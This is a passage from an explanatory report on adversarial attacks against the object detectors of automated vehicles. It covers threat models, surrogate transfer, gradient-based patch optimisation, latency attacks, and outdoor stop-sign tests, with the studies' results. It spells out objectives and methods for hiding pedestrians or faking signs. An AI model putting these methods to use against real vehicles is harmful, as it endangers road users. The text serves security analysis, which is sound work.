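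The best-known example is the work on Tesla's Autopilot that Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, published in 2019. *Too Good to Be Safe*, an academic account by Jing, Tang and colleagues from the lab and universities, describes how the team examined the software of a Tesla Model S. They had no source code, and the network ran on a graphics processor whose instructions the manufacturer had not documented. They identified the vision program, then watched it run to find where the camera image entered the processor's memory and where the lane detection result came out. They could then replace the camera image with an altered one and read the result.

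The team also found a file that described the network's architecture, including the size of the data in each layer. But they treated lane detection as a black box, trying altered images and using the results to choose the next ones, rather than calculating their attack from the weights. They compared five search methods, and particle swarm optimisation worked best. It moves a group of candidate solutions step by step towards the best ones found so far. The search produced small road markings that Autopilot detected as a lane.

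Their attack was black-box by the usual definition, yet it required deep access to the car's computer. "Black-box" refers to what the attacker knows about the network and is a poor guide to the work needed to obtain its outputs. The attack also targeted lane detection rather than object detection, in software from 2018, so it shows that a determined team could attack one production system this way, but not how hard it would be on a current car.

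### Insiders and break-ins

People who work on a car or its software may be able to get the model without reverse engineering. *Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, 2018) describes an "In-vehicle Miner" who extracts data from the car, such as its perception algorithms. The Miner may never attack a detector, but can sell the data to someone who wants to deceive the sensors. The person who carries out the attack therefore doesn't need to know the model, and could print a pattern that a specialist computed.

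Monteuuis and colleagues use "insider" for anyone with valid credentials on one of the vehicle's networks. The word more commonly suggests an employee, who might have access to the weights, the training data and the list of defences before the car goes on sale. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) lists insider access, breaking into the system and model extraction as ways to gain complete knowledge of the perception model. Its experiments assume the attacker has already broken in, and they use research vehicles that move at 1 to 2 metres per second and lack the security of commercial systems.

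An attacker with full control of a car's computer hardly needs an adversarial patch for that car, since they can change the detector's weights or its object list. Such access is more useful for learning about the model, because the attacker can copy the weights from a car they own and use them to compute a patch for cars whose computers they cannot access.

### Learning from the model's answers

An attacker who can query a detector sends it images and records its outputs. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) divides these attacks by the type of output. In a score-based attack, the detector returns confidence values, so the attacker can see that a change has lowered a pedestrian's score from 0.90 to 0.87 and continue in that direction. In a decision-based attack, the detector returns only the class, so the same change would appear to have no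 effect.

An attacker without the weights needs far more attempts to find an effective patch. A patch of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 colour values. An attacker with the weights can calculate how each one affects the score in a single backward pass through the network. Getting the same information without the weights, by changing one value at a time, would take 270,000 queries. At 30 images per second, that is two and a half hours, and a patch may need hundreds of such rounds. Query attacks therefore change many values at once or describe the pattern with fewer numbers. Jing and colleagues, for example, described their road markings by physical measurements, which left far fewer values to search than if they had chosen every pixel freely.

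Queries are practical only if the attacker has the detector on a workbench or can feed images to it in a car they own. An attacker at the roadside gets one attempt per passing car and sees whether it brakes, but braking depends on the tracker, the other sensors and the planner as well as the detector. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that large numbers of queries are expensive and easily raise an alarm.

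An attacker can also use the model's answers to copy it. In model extraction, an attacker obtains the model or builds an imitation. To build an imitation, they show the target many street images, record the boxes and scores it returns, and train their own network to reproduce them. The target's outputs replace the labels that people would otherwise have to draw. If 50,000 images were enough, collecting the answers at 30 images per second would take less than half an hour. The imitation will have different weights, but the attacker can inspect it fully and no longer needs access to the target.

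Such an imitation is one kind of surrogate model, a model the attacker holds and uses to prepare an attack on a model they can't access. The attacker can also get a surrogate without querying the target, by using any public detector or training one on public street images. This requires the least knowledge of the target, but it works only if the attack transfers, so that a patch computed on the surrogate also misleads the target.

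### Why attacks transfer, and when they fail

Networks trained to find people learn overlapping cues, such as the outline of head and shoulders, because these separate people from the background in almost any street image. A pattern that disrupts such a cue can mislead several networks. But the computation that produces a patch uses anything that lowers the surrogate's score, including peculiarities of that network, and a patch that relies on those peculiarities will fail on other networks.

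Attackers can try to prevent this by computing the patch on several surrogates at once, to make it less dependent on one network. They can also blank out random parts of the patch during the computation, so that the remaining parts have to work alone and the patch depends less on a few pixels. Smooth patterns also tend to transfer better than patterns with fine, high-contrast detail, according to research cited in *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026).

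Cao and colleagues tested how well a patch transfers when the attacker has only one surrogate and a public collection of low-resolution photos. They digitally pasted the patch onto every detected person in images from eight other collections, most recorded from cars. The attack counted as successful on an image only if at least one person had no box overlapping them. They repeated the test with random patterns for comparison, because any patch covers part of a person and can make them harder to detect.

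The table gives the results for a patch computed on YOLO v2, an early one-stage detector. SSD is another one-stage design.

| Target detector | Images with a hidden person, computed patch | Images with a hidden person, random pattern |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (the surrogate itself) | 71.3% | 16.4% |
| SSD | 49.5% | 18.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.5% | 23.1% |
| YOLO v5 | 35.7% | 22.1% |
| YOLO v4 | 31.2% | 18.2% |

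When the attacker did not know the target model, the attack lost between a third and more than half of its success rate. On YOLO v4 and v5, the computed patch was only 13 to 14 percentage points better than a random pattern. The effect is real, but an attacker with one chance at one car could hardly rely on it.

The strict rule about overlapping boxes makes these figures more meaningful than a fall in mAP. A patch from an earlier method, T-SEA, lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN to 53.4%, compared with 82.5% under the random pattern. But it hid a person completely in only 26.0% of images, about three percentage points more than the random pattern. Most of the damage came from misplaced or split boxes, and a car might still brake for those. However, counting whole images makes success easier in crowded scenes. If each of five pedestrians had an independent 10% chance of disappearing, at least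 one would disappear in 41% of images.

Knowing the target's weights was not always an advantage in this study. A patch computed on YOLO v5 hid a person from YOLO v5 in 45.3% of images, while one computed on SSD did so in 48.7%. Against YOLO v4, a patch computed on YOLO v4 itself worked in 25.7% of images and the SSD patch in 43.6%. The computation does not necessarily find the best possible patch, and some surrogates apparently produce patches that generalize better. An attacker might therefore gain more by computing patches on several public detectors than by stealing the target model.

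Huang and colleagues found a different pattern of transfer with printed clothing and cameras mounted high above the road. A texture computed on YOLO v5 succeeded against YOLO v2 in 87% of cases, but textures from YOLO detectors succeeded against Faster R-CNN in only 4 to 30%. Transfer also depended on direction, with success reaching about 74% from a transformer detector to YOLO but ranging from 16 to 62% in the opposite direction. Huang and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the detector families produce and learn their boxes.

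These figures need some caution. In another comparison in the same paper, a texture from YOLO v2 succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 79% of cases, well above the range of 4 to 30%. Huang and colleagues report that transfer is strongest within a detector family, but Cao and colleagues' patch from YOLO v2 transferred better to Faster R-CNN than to YOLO v4 or v5. The two teams used different viewpoints, pattern sizes and definitions of success, so an attacker cannot simply look up the best surrogate for a given target.

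Attacks developed on an old surrogate seem to work less well against newer detectors. With Huang and colleagues' texture, which was developed on YOLO v2, YOLO v8 still found 64% of the pedestrians, YOLO v10 found 67% and YOLO v12, from 2025, found 92%. With six of the seven earlier patterns they tested, all three detectors found at least 92%. The tests used the smallest version of each detector, and a production network trained on a carmaker's own images could differ from the surrogate even more.

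Using several surrogates helps somewhat. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed a patch on YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN together and tested it on SSD, which was not one of the surrogates. SSD's mAP was 32.1%, compared with 56.9% under a plain grey patch and 37.5% under an older patch computed on YOLO v5 alone. When they included SSD among the surrogates, its mAP fell to between 21.0% and 30.7%, depending on the combination. These mAP values don't show how many people or cars the detector missed completely.

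In *Vision Transformers* (2025), patches designed for convolutional detectors (networks that scan an image with small filters) also misled transformer-based image classifiers, in 40% to nearly 100% of cases depending on the classifier. The study did not compare these patches with random patterns, so any patch of that size might have caused some of these errors.

### Do researchers assume too much?

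*Crash Course* (Marchiori, Brighente and Conti, 2024) argues that many published attacks require more than a real attacker would have. It examines 14 of them for four common requirements: access to the model's parameters, access to its outputs, direct control over the input image, and the ability to place something physical in the scene. Manufacturers closely guard the parameters an attacker needs to calculate an attack from the model. Attackers can query the target's recognition model only if they own it, and can alter individual pixels only if they get into the vehicle's internal network. To use a patch, they must know which road the car will take.

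In their threat model, Marchiori and colleagues assume that the attacker has little access to the architecture, knows little about the training data, cannot easily manipulate sensor data in real time, and must cope with changing weather, light and traffic. They conclude that closed models reduce several threats at every level of automation. They admit that keeping models closed is "security by obscurity", protection that depends on nobody finding out how a system works, but consider it the best option until effective defences exist.

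Much of this is convincing as a criticism of research practice. A success rate measured with full access to the model's weights shows what an attacker can achieve under ideal conditions, and readers can easily mistake it for the risk on the road.

The paper is a short work in progress based on a literature review, though, and it leaves tests on a practical vehicle platform to future work. The Tesla study is not among the paper's 14 attacks, but it directly answers one of the paper's objections, because the team obtained a production car's vision software and queried it.

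Their argument about transfer also weakens their conclusion. They accept that an attacker can use a surrogate, but cite 2023 research in which simple image changes, made without any calculation from a model, often worked better than transferred attacks. If that is true for cars, a closed model offers little protection, because the attacker can make those changes without it. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that calculation does help, since their computed patches did better than random patterns on every detector. But a public surrogate was enough to gain that advantage, and secrecy again prevented only part of the attack.

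Secrecy is weaker still once a carmaker sells the same detector in many cars. Each car contains the weights, and although encryption makes them harder to copy, the car's computer must decrypt them to run the detector. Jing and colleagues assume that cars of the same model share a lane detection module, so an attacker needs to reverse-engineer only one. The attacker can then sell or publish the result for others to use.

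Replacing a stolen detector takes longer than replacing a stolen password, because the company must train and test a new network, which may have the same weakness. *Beyond Crash* (2026) considers an attacker whose copy of the model is out of date because the victim's car has received an update. The researchers computed a patch on one driving model and tested it on another with a somewhat different architecture, including a version with further training. Both models used the same type of image network. The patch reached 100% on one measure of success and did about as well on another as a patch made with the victim's own weights. This is a single test with two closely related research models, but a carmaker's successive versions are probably closely related too.

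Secrecy protects robotaxis better than private cars. An attacker can ride in a robotaxi and watch how it behaves, but cannot buy one and take its computer apart, and so has to rely on a leak, a break-in, a stolen vehicle or a surrogate model. For private cars, secrecy mainly delays the first successful attack and makes it more expensive. A threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the vehicle cybersecurity procedure in ISO/SAE 21434, can account for this by assigning points for the knowledge an attack requires. Those points can become outdated as soon as someone publishes the model's weights.

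## How does knowledge of the model become a false detection?

An attacker who has a copy of the detector, or a surrogate for it, can compute a false detection step by step. A program makes small changes to an image, checks how each one would affect the detector's output, and keeps those that move the output towards the error the attacker wants. The calculation is much the same for a sticker as for altered camera data.

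### The attack as an optimisation problem

A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels is a list of 1,228,800 brightness values, each between 0 and 1. Call the list x and the detector f, so that f(x) stands for the boxes, classes and scores that the detector returns. The attacker adds a change d, which is a list of the same length, and the detector then returns f(x + d). The attacker's problem is to

maximise J(f(x + d)) over all d in S.

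J is the attacker's objective, a number that increases as the output gets closer to the desired error. An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian could set J to the negative of the pedestrian's confidence score. S, the permitted set, contains every change the attacker is able and willing to make.

An attacker who controls the image data can alter every value but usually wants the change to be hard to see, so S is the set of changes that move no value by more than a limit ε. Researchers often set ε to 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. For a sticker, S allows large changes inside one area and none outside it. In both cases, every value of x + d must stay between 0 and 1.

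The size of ε strongly affects how many objects the detector finds. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, computed nearly invisible patterns against a YOLOv3 detector trained on infrared footage of mostly military vehicles. The detector found 70% of the vehicles without a pattern, 72% with ε at 4/255, 14% at 5/255, 37% at 6/255 and 4% at 8/255. The decline was uneven; the method searches for a good pattern but does not always find the best one that S allows.

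### Following the gradient

An attacker with the weights uses the gradient of J, ∇J, which has one number for each value in the image. Each number is the rate at which J changes as that value increases slightly. If the number for one value is −3, raising that value by 0.01 lowers J by about 0.03, so an attacker who wants to raise J lowers the value instead.

Developers use the same calculation to train the detector, adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. The attacker leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the image to produce an error.

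Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the gradient into an attack with a single step:

d = ε · sign(∇J).

The sign function replaces every positive number with +1 and every negative number with −1, so each value in the image moves by the full ε in the direction that raises J. The attacker can ignore the size of the gradient at each value, because each value has its own limit and a smaller change would have less effect. On a simple linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, this step raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The limit was 0.25, which is large, but people can still read black-and-white digits after such a change.

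For a linear model, the signed step is the best possible change within the limit. In a deep network the gradient shifts as the image changes, so a direction that helps at first may stop helping halfway. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

dₜ₊₁ = Π(dₜ + α · sign(∇J)), with ∇J calculated at x + dₜ.

Here t counts the steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside S back to the nearest permitted one. Suppose ε is 8/255 and α is 2/255. A value that moves in the same direction four times reaches its limit. A fifth step would take it to 10/255, and the projection returns it to 8/255. If the gradient then changes sign, the value drops to 6/255. For a patch, the projection also sets every change outside the patch to zero. (The name says "descent" because researchers often write the problem as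 minimising a loss, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.)

An attacker who can only query the detector has the same J and S, but must estimate the gradient from the detector's outputs or search without it.

### A toy case

A toy model, far simpler than any real detector, shows why tiny changes to an image can have a large effect. The model multiplies each of 10,000 image values by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, then adds the results and a constant to get the logit, z. The confidence score is 1/(1 + e^−z), so a logit of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5. The example starts at a logit of 2.94, which gives a confidence of 0.95.

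The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by two brightness steps (2/255, or about 0.0078) and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the logit by 0.05 × 0.0078, or about 0.0004. Together, the 10,000 changes lower it by 3.92, to −0.98. The confidence falls to 0.27, below a threshold of 0.5.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, because about half of them raise the logit and the rest lower it. Their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so the logit moves by about 100 × 0.0004, or 0.04. This is a hundredth of the shift from the aligned change, and the confidence stays at about 0.95.

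Goodfellow and colleagues show that an attacker can change a linear model's logit by up to ε × m × n, where ε is the limit on the change to each input value, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of values. The attacker can therefore change the logit more when the image has more values, even if ε stays the same.

A patch achieves a similar effect with a few large changes. If the attacker alters 200 of the 10,000 values by 0.5 each, the logit falls by 200 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 5, to −2.06, and the confidence drops to 0.11. A random pattern of the same strength on those 200 values would typically move the logit by about 0.35, which leaves the confidence above 0.9.

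Van Lier and colleagues measured the same contrast in a real detector, even though real networks are not linear, their weights vary, and a pixel that is already bright has little room to get brighter. Their computed pattern reduced the mAP by 89% on average over seven distances, while random noise with the same limit reduced it by 1%. They also shuffled the values of the computed pattern, which kept the strength of every change but destroyed the arrangement. This version reduced the mAP by only 16%, so the arrangement accounts for most of the damage.

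### An objective for each aim

A detector computes N candidate boxes before it removes weak ones and duplicates. *A Man-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) describes each candidate i by its box bᵢ, a confidence cᵢ that the box contains any object, and a list of class probabilities pᵢ. Many detectors multiply cᵢ by the probability of the most likely class to get a score sᵢ, and remove candidates whose score is below a threshold. The attacker can build an objective from these parts for each kind of error.

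| Aim | What the attacker maximises | Result if the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | Minus the sum of sᵢ over all candidates on the object | Every box on the object falls below the threshold |
| Create an object | sᵢ of one or more candidates at a chosen place | A box appears where there is nothing |
| Change the class | Probability of the wrong class minus that of the right class, for candidates on the object | The box stays but has the wrong label |
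| Move the box | Minus the IoU between the returned box and the true one | The box no longer fits the object |
| Slow the processing | The number of candidates above the threshold | Later steps have far more boxes to process |

The formulas in the table are the simplest versions, and published attacks vary them. Wu and colleagues sum confidence times class probability over all candidates. Maximising this sum fills the image with false boxes, and minimising it removes the real ones. In another version, they divide by a term that grows with box size, so that maximising the objective also shrinks the false boxes. Van Lier and colleagues use the detector's training loss function but set the correct answer for every image to an empty list, so each step moves the output closer to "no objects".

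Attackers can also combine aims. To move a pedestrian's box without losing it, for example, an attacker could add a term to the objective that keeps the box's confidence score high, because the detector discards boxes that score below the threshold.

### Why a detector is harder to silence than a classifier

To hide a pedestrian from a detector, an attacker has to suppress every candidate box on that pedestrian, whereas fooling a classifier only requires raising the score of one wrong class above that of the right one. YOLOv8 computes 8,400 candidate boxes for an image of 640 by 640 pixels, and many of them may cover the same pedestrian.

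These duplicates act as spares. In the earlier example, a detector returned three boxes for one pedestrian, with scores of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.70. If an attacker lowers the highest score to 0.40, the threshold of 0.5 removes that box. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the second box because no stronger one overlaps it, so the pedestrian stays on the list with a score of 0.85. If the attacker lowers that score below 0.5 too, the third box takes its place. The pedestrian disappears from the list only when all three scores are below 0.5.

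This affects the choice of objective. If J contains only the highest score, each step lowers the score of one box, and the next step may partly reverse that while lowering another's. Summing over all candidates avoids this, but uses some of the limited change on boxes that are already below the threshold. As a compromise, an attacker can sum only the amount by which each score exceeds the threshold.

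The task is still easier than it would be if the boxes' scores were independent. Neighbouring candidates depend on largely the same pixels, so a change that lowers one score tends to lower the others. If 20 candidates each had an independent 95% chance of falling below the threshold, all 20 would do so in only 36% of images, but the correlation between scores should make the real figure higher.

Creating an object is easier than hiding one, at least within a single image. The attacker needs to raise only one candidate's score above the threshold, and may be free to choose the easiest of thousands. A box that appears in only one image may not affect the car, though, because the tracker usually waits for several frames.

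Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN add a further complication because the regions they propose can change whenever the image does. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, mentions an attack that deals with this by averaging the objective over many proposed regions. The averaging comes from a method developed for printed patterns.

### Making a printed pattern survive distance, angle and light

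Printing, distance, viewing angle and lighting all alter a poster's pattern before it reaches the detector, so a change computed for one exact image rarely survives. Suppose a pattern alternates between bright and dark squares, and each square fills one pixel of the camera image. At twice the distance, each pixel covers four squares, two bright and two dark, and the camera records plain grey. According to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), such difficulties led some researchers to conclude that physical attacks were not a threat.

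Anish Athalye and colleagues proposed a solution in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), which they called expectation over transformation. The attacker no longer maximises J for one image but its average over many views:

maximise E[J(f(t(x, d)))] over all d in S, with t drawn from T.

Here t is one possible view of the pattern, such as at 20 metres, turned by 15 degrees, in weak light. T is the range of such views, with a probability for each, and E is the average over T. In practice, the program draws a few random views at each step, calculates the gradient for each and follows the average gradient. Athalye and colleagues used this method to make three-dimensional objects that fooled image classifiers from many viewpoints.

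This table uses invented figures for a toy case to show the effect of the average. The logit starts at 2.94, so a pattern has to lower it by more than 2.94 to get the confidence below 0.5.

| Pattern | Logit reduction at 10 m | At 20 m | At 40 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| B | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| C | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

B is the better choice on average, since it hides the object at all three distances, although A works better at 10 metres. Making a pattern robust usually weakens it in some views, because the same few pixels have to work in every view.

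Pattern C shows a weakness of the plain average. It has the highest average of the three but hides the object only at 10 metres, where most of the reduction is more than needed. An attacker can correct for this by capping each reduction at 2.94 before averaging. The average for C then drops to about 1.5, while B's is 2.94.

The method makes the pattern robust only to variations that the attacker includes in T. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023) lists camera position, camera properties, lighting, partial occlusion and deformation of the patch, and says that the transformations should ideally imitate how the patch could look in the real world. An attacker who leaves out rain, or who doesn't know how the car's image signal processor changes colours, may produce a pattern that works only in the lab.

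Van Lier and colleagues' results suggest how far this kind of robustness extends, although they added their pattern to recorded video instead of printing it. They randomly varied the zoom, perspective and brightness while computing the pattern. A pattern computed only on vehicles at 1,500 metres reduced the mAP by 78% to 100% at seven other distances between 1,000 and 4,500 metres. When they applied patterns to footage from a different type of camera or time of day, the reduction was only 2% to 42%. They had trained a separate detector for each kind of footage, so both the images and the model had changed, and the experiment can't show which change mattered more.

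### Changing the image between camera and detector

An attacker who controls the link from the camera can write the change directly into the pixels, so distance and viewing angle do not distort it. But the street looks different in every frame. To avoid recalculating the change each time, the attacker can compute a universal perturbation, a single change d that raises the average of J over many images. This is the same idea as expectation over transformation, except that the average is over scenes instead of views of one pattern.

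Wu and colleagues tested this for an attacker positioned between a USB camera and the computer that runs the detector. The attacker doesn't need to break into the computer's operating system, but does need the detector's weights to calculate the gradient, so this is a white-box attack in the terms of the previous section. They write in their conclusion that the approach makes no assumption about access to the detection system, but this is true only of how the attacker delivers the change.

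Wu and colleagues targeted YOLO, using a standard collection of everyday photos to study how the calculation develops from step to step and the driving simulator CARLA to test the universal perturbation, which was meant to create as many false boxes as possible. They recorded 30 seconds of driving on each of seven simulated maps at ten frames per second, or about 300 images per map, covering different areas, weather and times of day. They computed the perturbation on one map, with a limit of eight brightness steps, and tested it on all seven.

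They measured the average rise in the confidence logit, the number of boxes left after non-maximum suppression, and the share of boxes that the attack left unchanged. They did not use mAP because it falls to about zero both when an attack removes every real box and when it adds many false ones. They compared their attack with TOG, an earlier method that van Lier and colleagues later used to hide vehicles. The table shows the results after 100 iterations.

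| Measure | Wu and colleagues, training map | Wu and colleagues, other six maps | TOG, training map | TOG, other six maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in confidence logit | 7.1 | 3.8 to 6.2 | 2.7 | 0.8 to 2.5 |
| Boxes per image | 346 | 25 to 100 | 2.7 | 0.7 to 3.2 |
| Boxes unchanged by the attack | 0.08% | 0.3% to 11% | 43% | 65% to 97% |

A rise of 4 in the logit would take a candidate from a confidence of 0.02 to 0.5, which would help explain why so many candidates passed the threshold. The perturbation also produced false boxes on maps that were not used to compute it, though far fewer.

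Wu and colleagues attribute much of their attack's advantage over TOG to reducing the step size after every round. Smaller steps let the false boxes settle instead of jumping to new positions, as they did with a fixed step size. But most of the gap must have another cause, because after the first round, before any reduction in step size could take effect, their attack already produced 166 boxes per image on the training map and TOG produced about 4. The two attacks also differ in their objective and their starting point.

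They also computed changes for individual images, starting from the change for the previous frame and taking only one step per frame. This let them process 12.4 images per second on a desktop graphics card, whereas Chernikova and colleagues had needed 5 to 25 seconds per image. Calculation time is therefore less of an obstacle on a live link than it seemed in 2019, at least for an attacker with a powerful computer.

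These results are weak evidence about production cars, because a USB camera is much easier to intercept than a dedicated automotive link and the CARLA figures come from simulated video. An image with 100 false boxes also bears little resemblance to one of a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, and a simple check on the number of objects would detect it. But that many boxes can still do damage because the computer needs time to process them.

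### Slowing the detector with too many boxes

At 30 frames per second, the computer has about 33 milliseconds to process each image. In a latency attack, the attacker tries to make processing take longer than that, so that the planner receives its list of objects late. These attacks have usually targeted non-maximum suppression, because its workload depends on what is in the image. In the worst case, no boxes overlap enough to be deleted, so it must compare every box with every other. For n boxes, that takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000.

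The attacker therefore wants many candidates above the threshold, preferably small ones that hardly overlap. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) describes two well-known attacks that do this. Overload raises the candidates' confidence. Phantom Sponges also shrinks the boxes and has a term that preserves the detections of real objects, so a test of accuracy alone might not reveal the attack. According to *Overload* (2023), earlier research had largely ignored the time that non-maximum suppression takes, because it is negligible on the powerful graphics processors researchers normally use. It can matter on smaller computers.

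*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the results of latency attacks. Overload's developers reported that a single image could take ten times as long to process. In another attack, Groundswell, the number of candidates rose 188-fold, from 101 to about 19,000, but the total processing time rose only 2.7-fold, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. The detector also found just 18% of the objects it had found before. A gentler version that preserved 64% of them took 24 milliseconds, which is within the time available at 30 frames per second. An attacker apparently has to accept a shorter delay to make the attack less conspicuous.

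Altered weights can cause delays as well. The survey cites an experiment in which 31 flipped bits made processing up to 71.6 milliseconds slower.

*Latency NMS Attacks*, an independent study presented at NeurIPS in 2025, tested four of these attacks, including Overload and Phantom Sponges, and concluded that they have very limited effects in realistic settings. The tests covered 15 YOLO models and seven hardware platforms, and the attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or even between sizes of the same version. Detectors also limit how many candidates they pass to non-maximum suppression. The limit is 25,000 in YOLOv5 and 8,000 in YOLOv8, and because the work grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates, the lower limit cuts the worst-case work to about a tenth. When non-maximum suppression ran on a graphics processor, no attack could produce enough candidates to exceed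 a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On an ordinary processor, an attack on YOLOv5 could still cause a delay of 2 seconds.

This is fairly strong evidence against the early claims, but the test covered only one family of detectors. Its conclusion about hardware comes from timing non-maximum suppression on artificial sets of boxes, not from running every attack on every platform. A budget of 100 milliseconds is also long for a car that processes 30 frames per second, because it allows a delay of three frames.

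The tracker may be a better target than non-maximum suppression, since it has to match new boxes with the objects it already knows. With 10 known objects and 10 boxes there are 100 possible pairs, and with 100 of each there are 10,000. False objects also stay in the tracker's memory for several frames, so its workload can grow from one frame to the next. *SlowPerception* (2024) includes the tracker in its attack and gives fixed limits on non-maximum suppression as one reason that step is hard to slow. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports measurements of a similar attack, SlowTrack, on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles. The number of objects in the tracker's memory rose from about 20 to 1,678, and tracking time from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds. A standard measure of tracking accuracy fell from 57 to 1, so the object list was too inaccurate to use as well as late.

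Newer detectors such as YOLOv10 and RT-DETR work without non-maximum suppression, and their processing time hardly depends on the image. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested in *TrackFlood* whether an attacker could still slow the tracker that receives their boxes. Their objective counts the boxes above the confidence threshold. A plain count has no useful gradient because it changes only when a box crosses the threshold, so they used a gradual count. With a threshold of 0.25, a box with a confidence of 0.24 counts as 0.38, one with 0.26 as 0.62, and one with 0.90 as 1. A second term rewards boxes that are far apart, because the tracker might otherwise merge them into one object.

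With a universal perturbation limited to 8/255, the detectors' own processing time changed by no more than 1%. Detection and tracking together took between 1.09 and 1.47 times as long with ByteTrack, a common tracker, and no image missed the 33-millisecond deadline. The delays became severe only at 32/255, a much more visible change, where one combination of detector and tracker took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the detector fully and controls the pixels between camera and detector. The researchers have not yet tested it with printed patterns or projected light.

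## Do the attacks work on real roads and production cars?

On a road, an attacker usually has to print or project a pattern that works despite street conditions, the camera and the car's movement. Researchers have shown that some patterns work on public detectors and some on production cars, but success rates on production cars ranged from 7% in one study to 97% in another. Much of this difference probably comes from the attacker's goal, because making a traffic sign appear is easier than hiding one.

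### What happens to a pattern on its way to the detector

A pattern loses detail with distance, so it stops working beyond a certain range. Liu, Liu and colleagues' 2025 study, *L-HAWK*, tested patches that work only under laser light. The patches were 60 centimetres wide and made a detector report a false stop sign, but they had almost no effect more than 12 metres from the camera. At 13 metres, a patch filled about 31 by 31 pixels.

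The viewing angle also distorts a pattern, which appears half as wide from 60 degrees to the side. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that printed sign patches kept some of their effect at several distances and angles, but the researchers used A4 paper, so their signs were much smaller than real ones. A half-size sign at 5 metres fills as many pixels as a full-size sign at 10 metres, so such a test can simulate distance, but not the blur and changing light of a real approach. According to Gupta and Passerone, Oh and Yang took a similar shortcut by putting camouflage on a scale model of a vehicle and testing detectors in a driving simulator.

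Motion blur is worst at close range. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 14 centimetres during an exposure of 10 milliseconds. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 3 metres to the side and 10 metres ahead shifts by about 4 pixels in that time, which smears fine detail. At 30 metres, the shift is only half a pixel. As the car approaches, a pattern on the sign therefore becomes larger in the image but also more blurred. Cameras need longer exposures in the dark, which increases the blur.

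Light affects some patterns much more than others. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) filmed posters that a detector mistakes for traffic signs (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*). The detector reported a stop sign in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. For posters meant to be detected as a 5 km/h speed limit sign, the rate stayed above 96% in all three conditions.

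Printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show, so a computed pattern may come out duller than intended. Liu and colleagues therefore penalised colours that an ordinary printer cannot produce. The camera's image signal processor changes the colours again, and expectation over transformation helps only if the attacker has anticipated that change.

### Stop-sign stickers and the doubts about them

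In the best-known early demonstration, from 2017, four black and white stickers on a stop sign could make a computer vision system read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign (Fortune, 2020). Kevin Eykholt and colleagues, who published the work in 2018, tested the stickers on a classifier, not a detector.

Also in 2017, Jiajun Lu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about detectors in their paper *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. They photographed altered stop signs from different distances and angles, and the networks still recognised most of them correctly. They argued that a pattern works only within a narrow range of distances, so a moving car would soon reach a distance at which the pattern fails.

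Later attacks did succeed against detectors. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six studies from 2017 to 2024 that used printed patches or posters to hide signs or create false ones. The earliest is by Lu and two of his co-authors, who hid a sign from a detector only months after their sceptical paper. The list also includes RP2, which Eykholt and colleagues extended from classifiers to detectors.

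Wang and colleagues recreated three of these attacks, printed the patterns and tested them outdoors. The table shows how often each attack hid a stop sign from the detector used to compute its pattern. Zhao and colleagues published SIB in 2019, and Jia and colleagues published FTE in 2022.

| Distance to the sign | RP2 on YOLO v2 | SIB on YOLO v3 | FTE on YOLO v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
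| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |

Based on these figures, Lu and colleagues were too optimistic about detectors, since a printed pattern can hide a sign for much of a car's approach. But they were right that the effect depends heavily on distance. Even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, each attack had a range of distances at which the detector still found the sign in at least four frames out of ten. Whether that is enough for the car to respond to the sign depends on what its software does with a few correct detections.

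### The first tests on production cars

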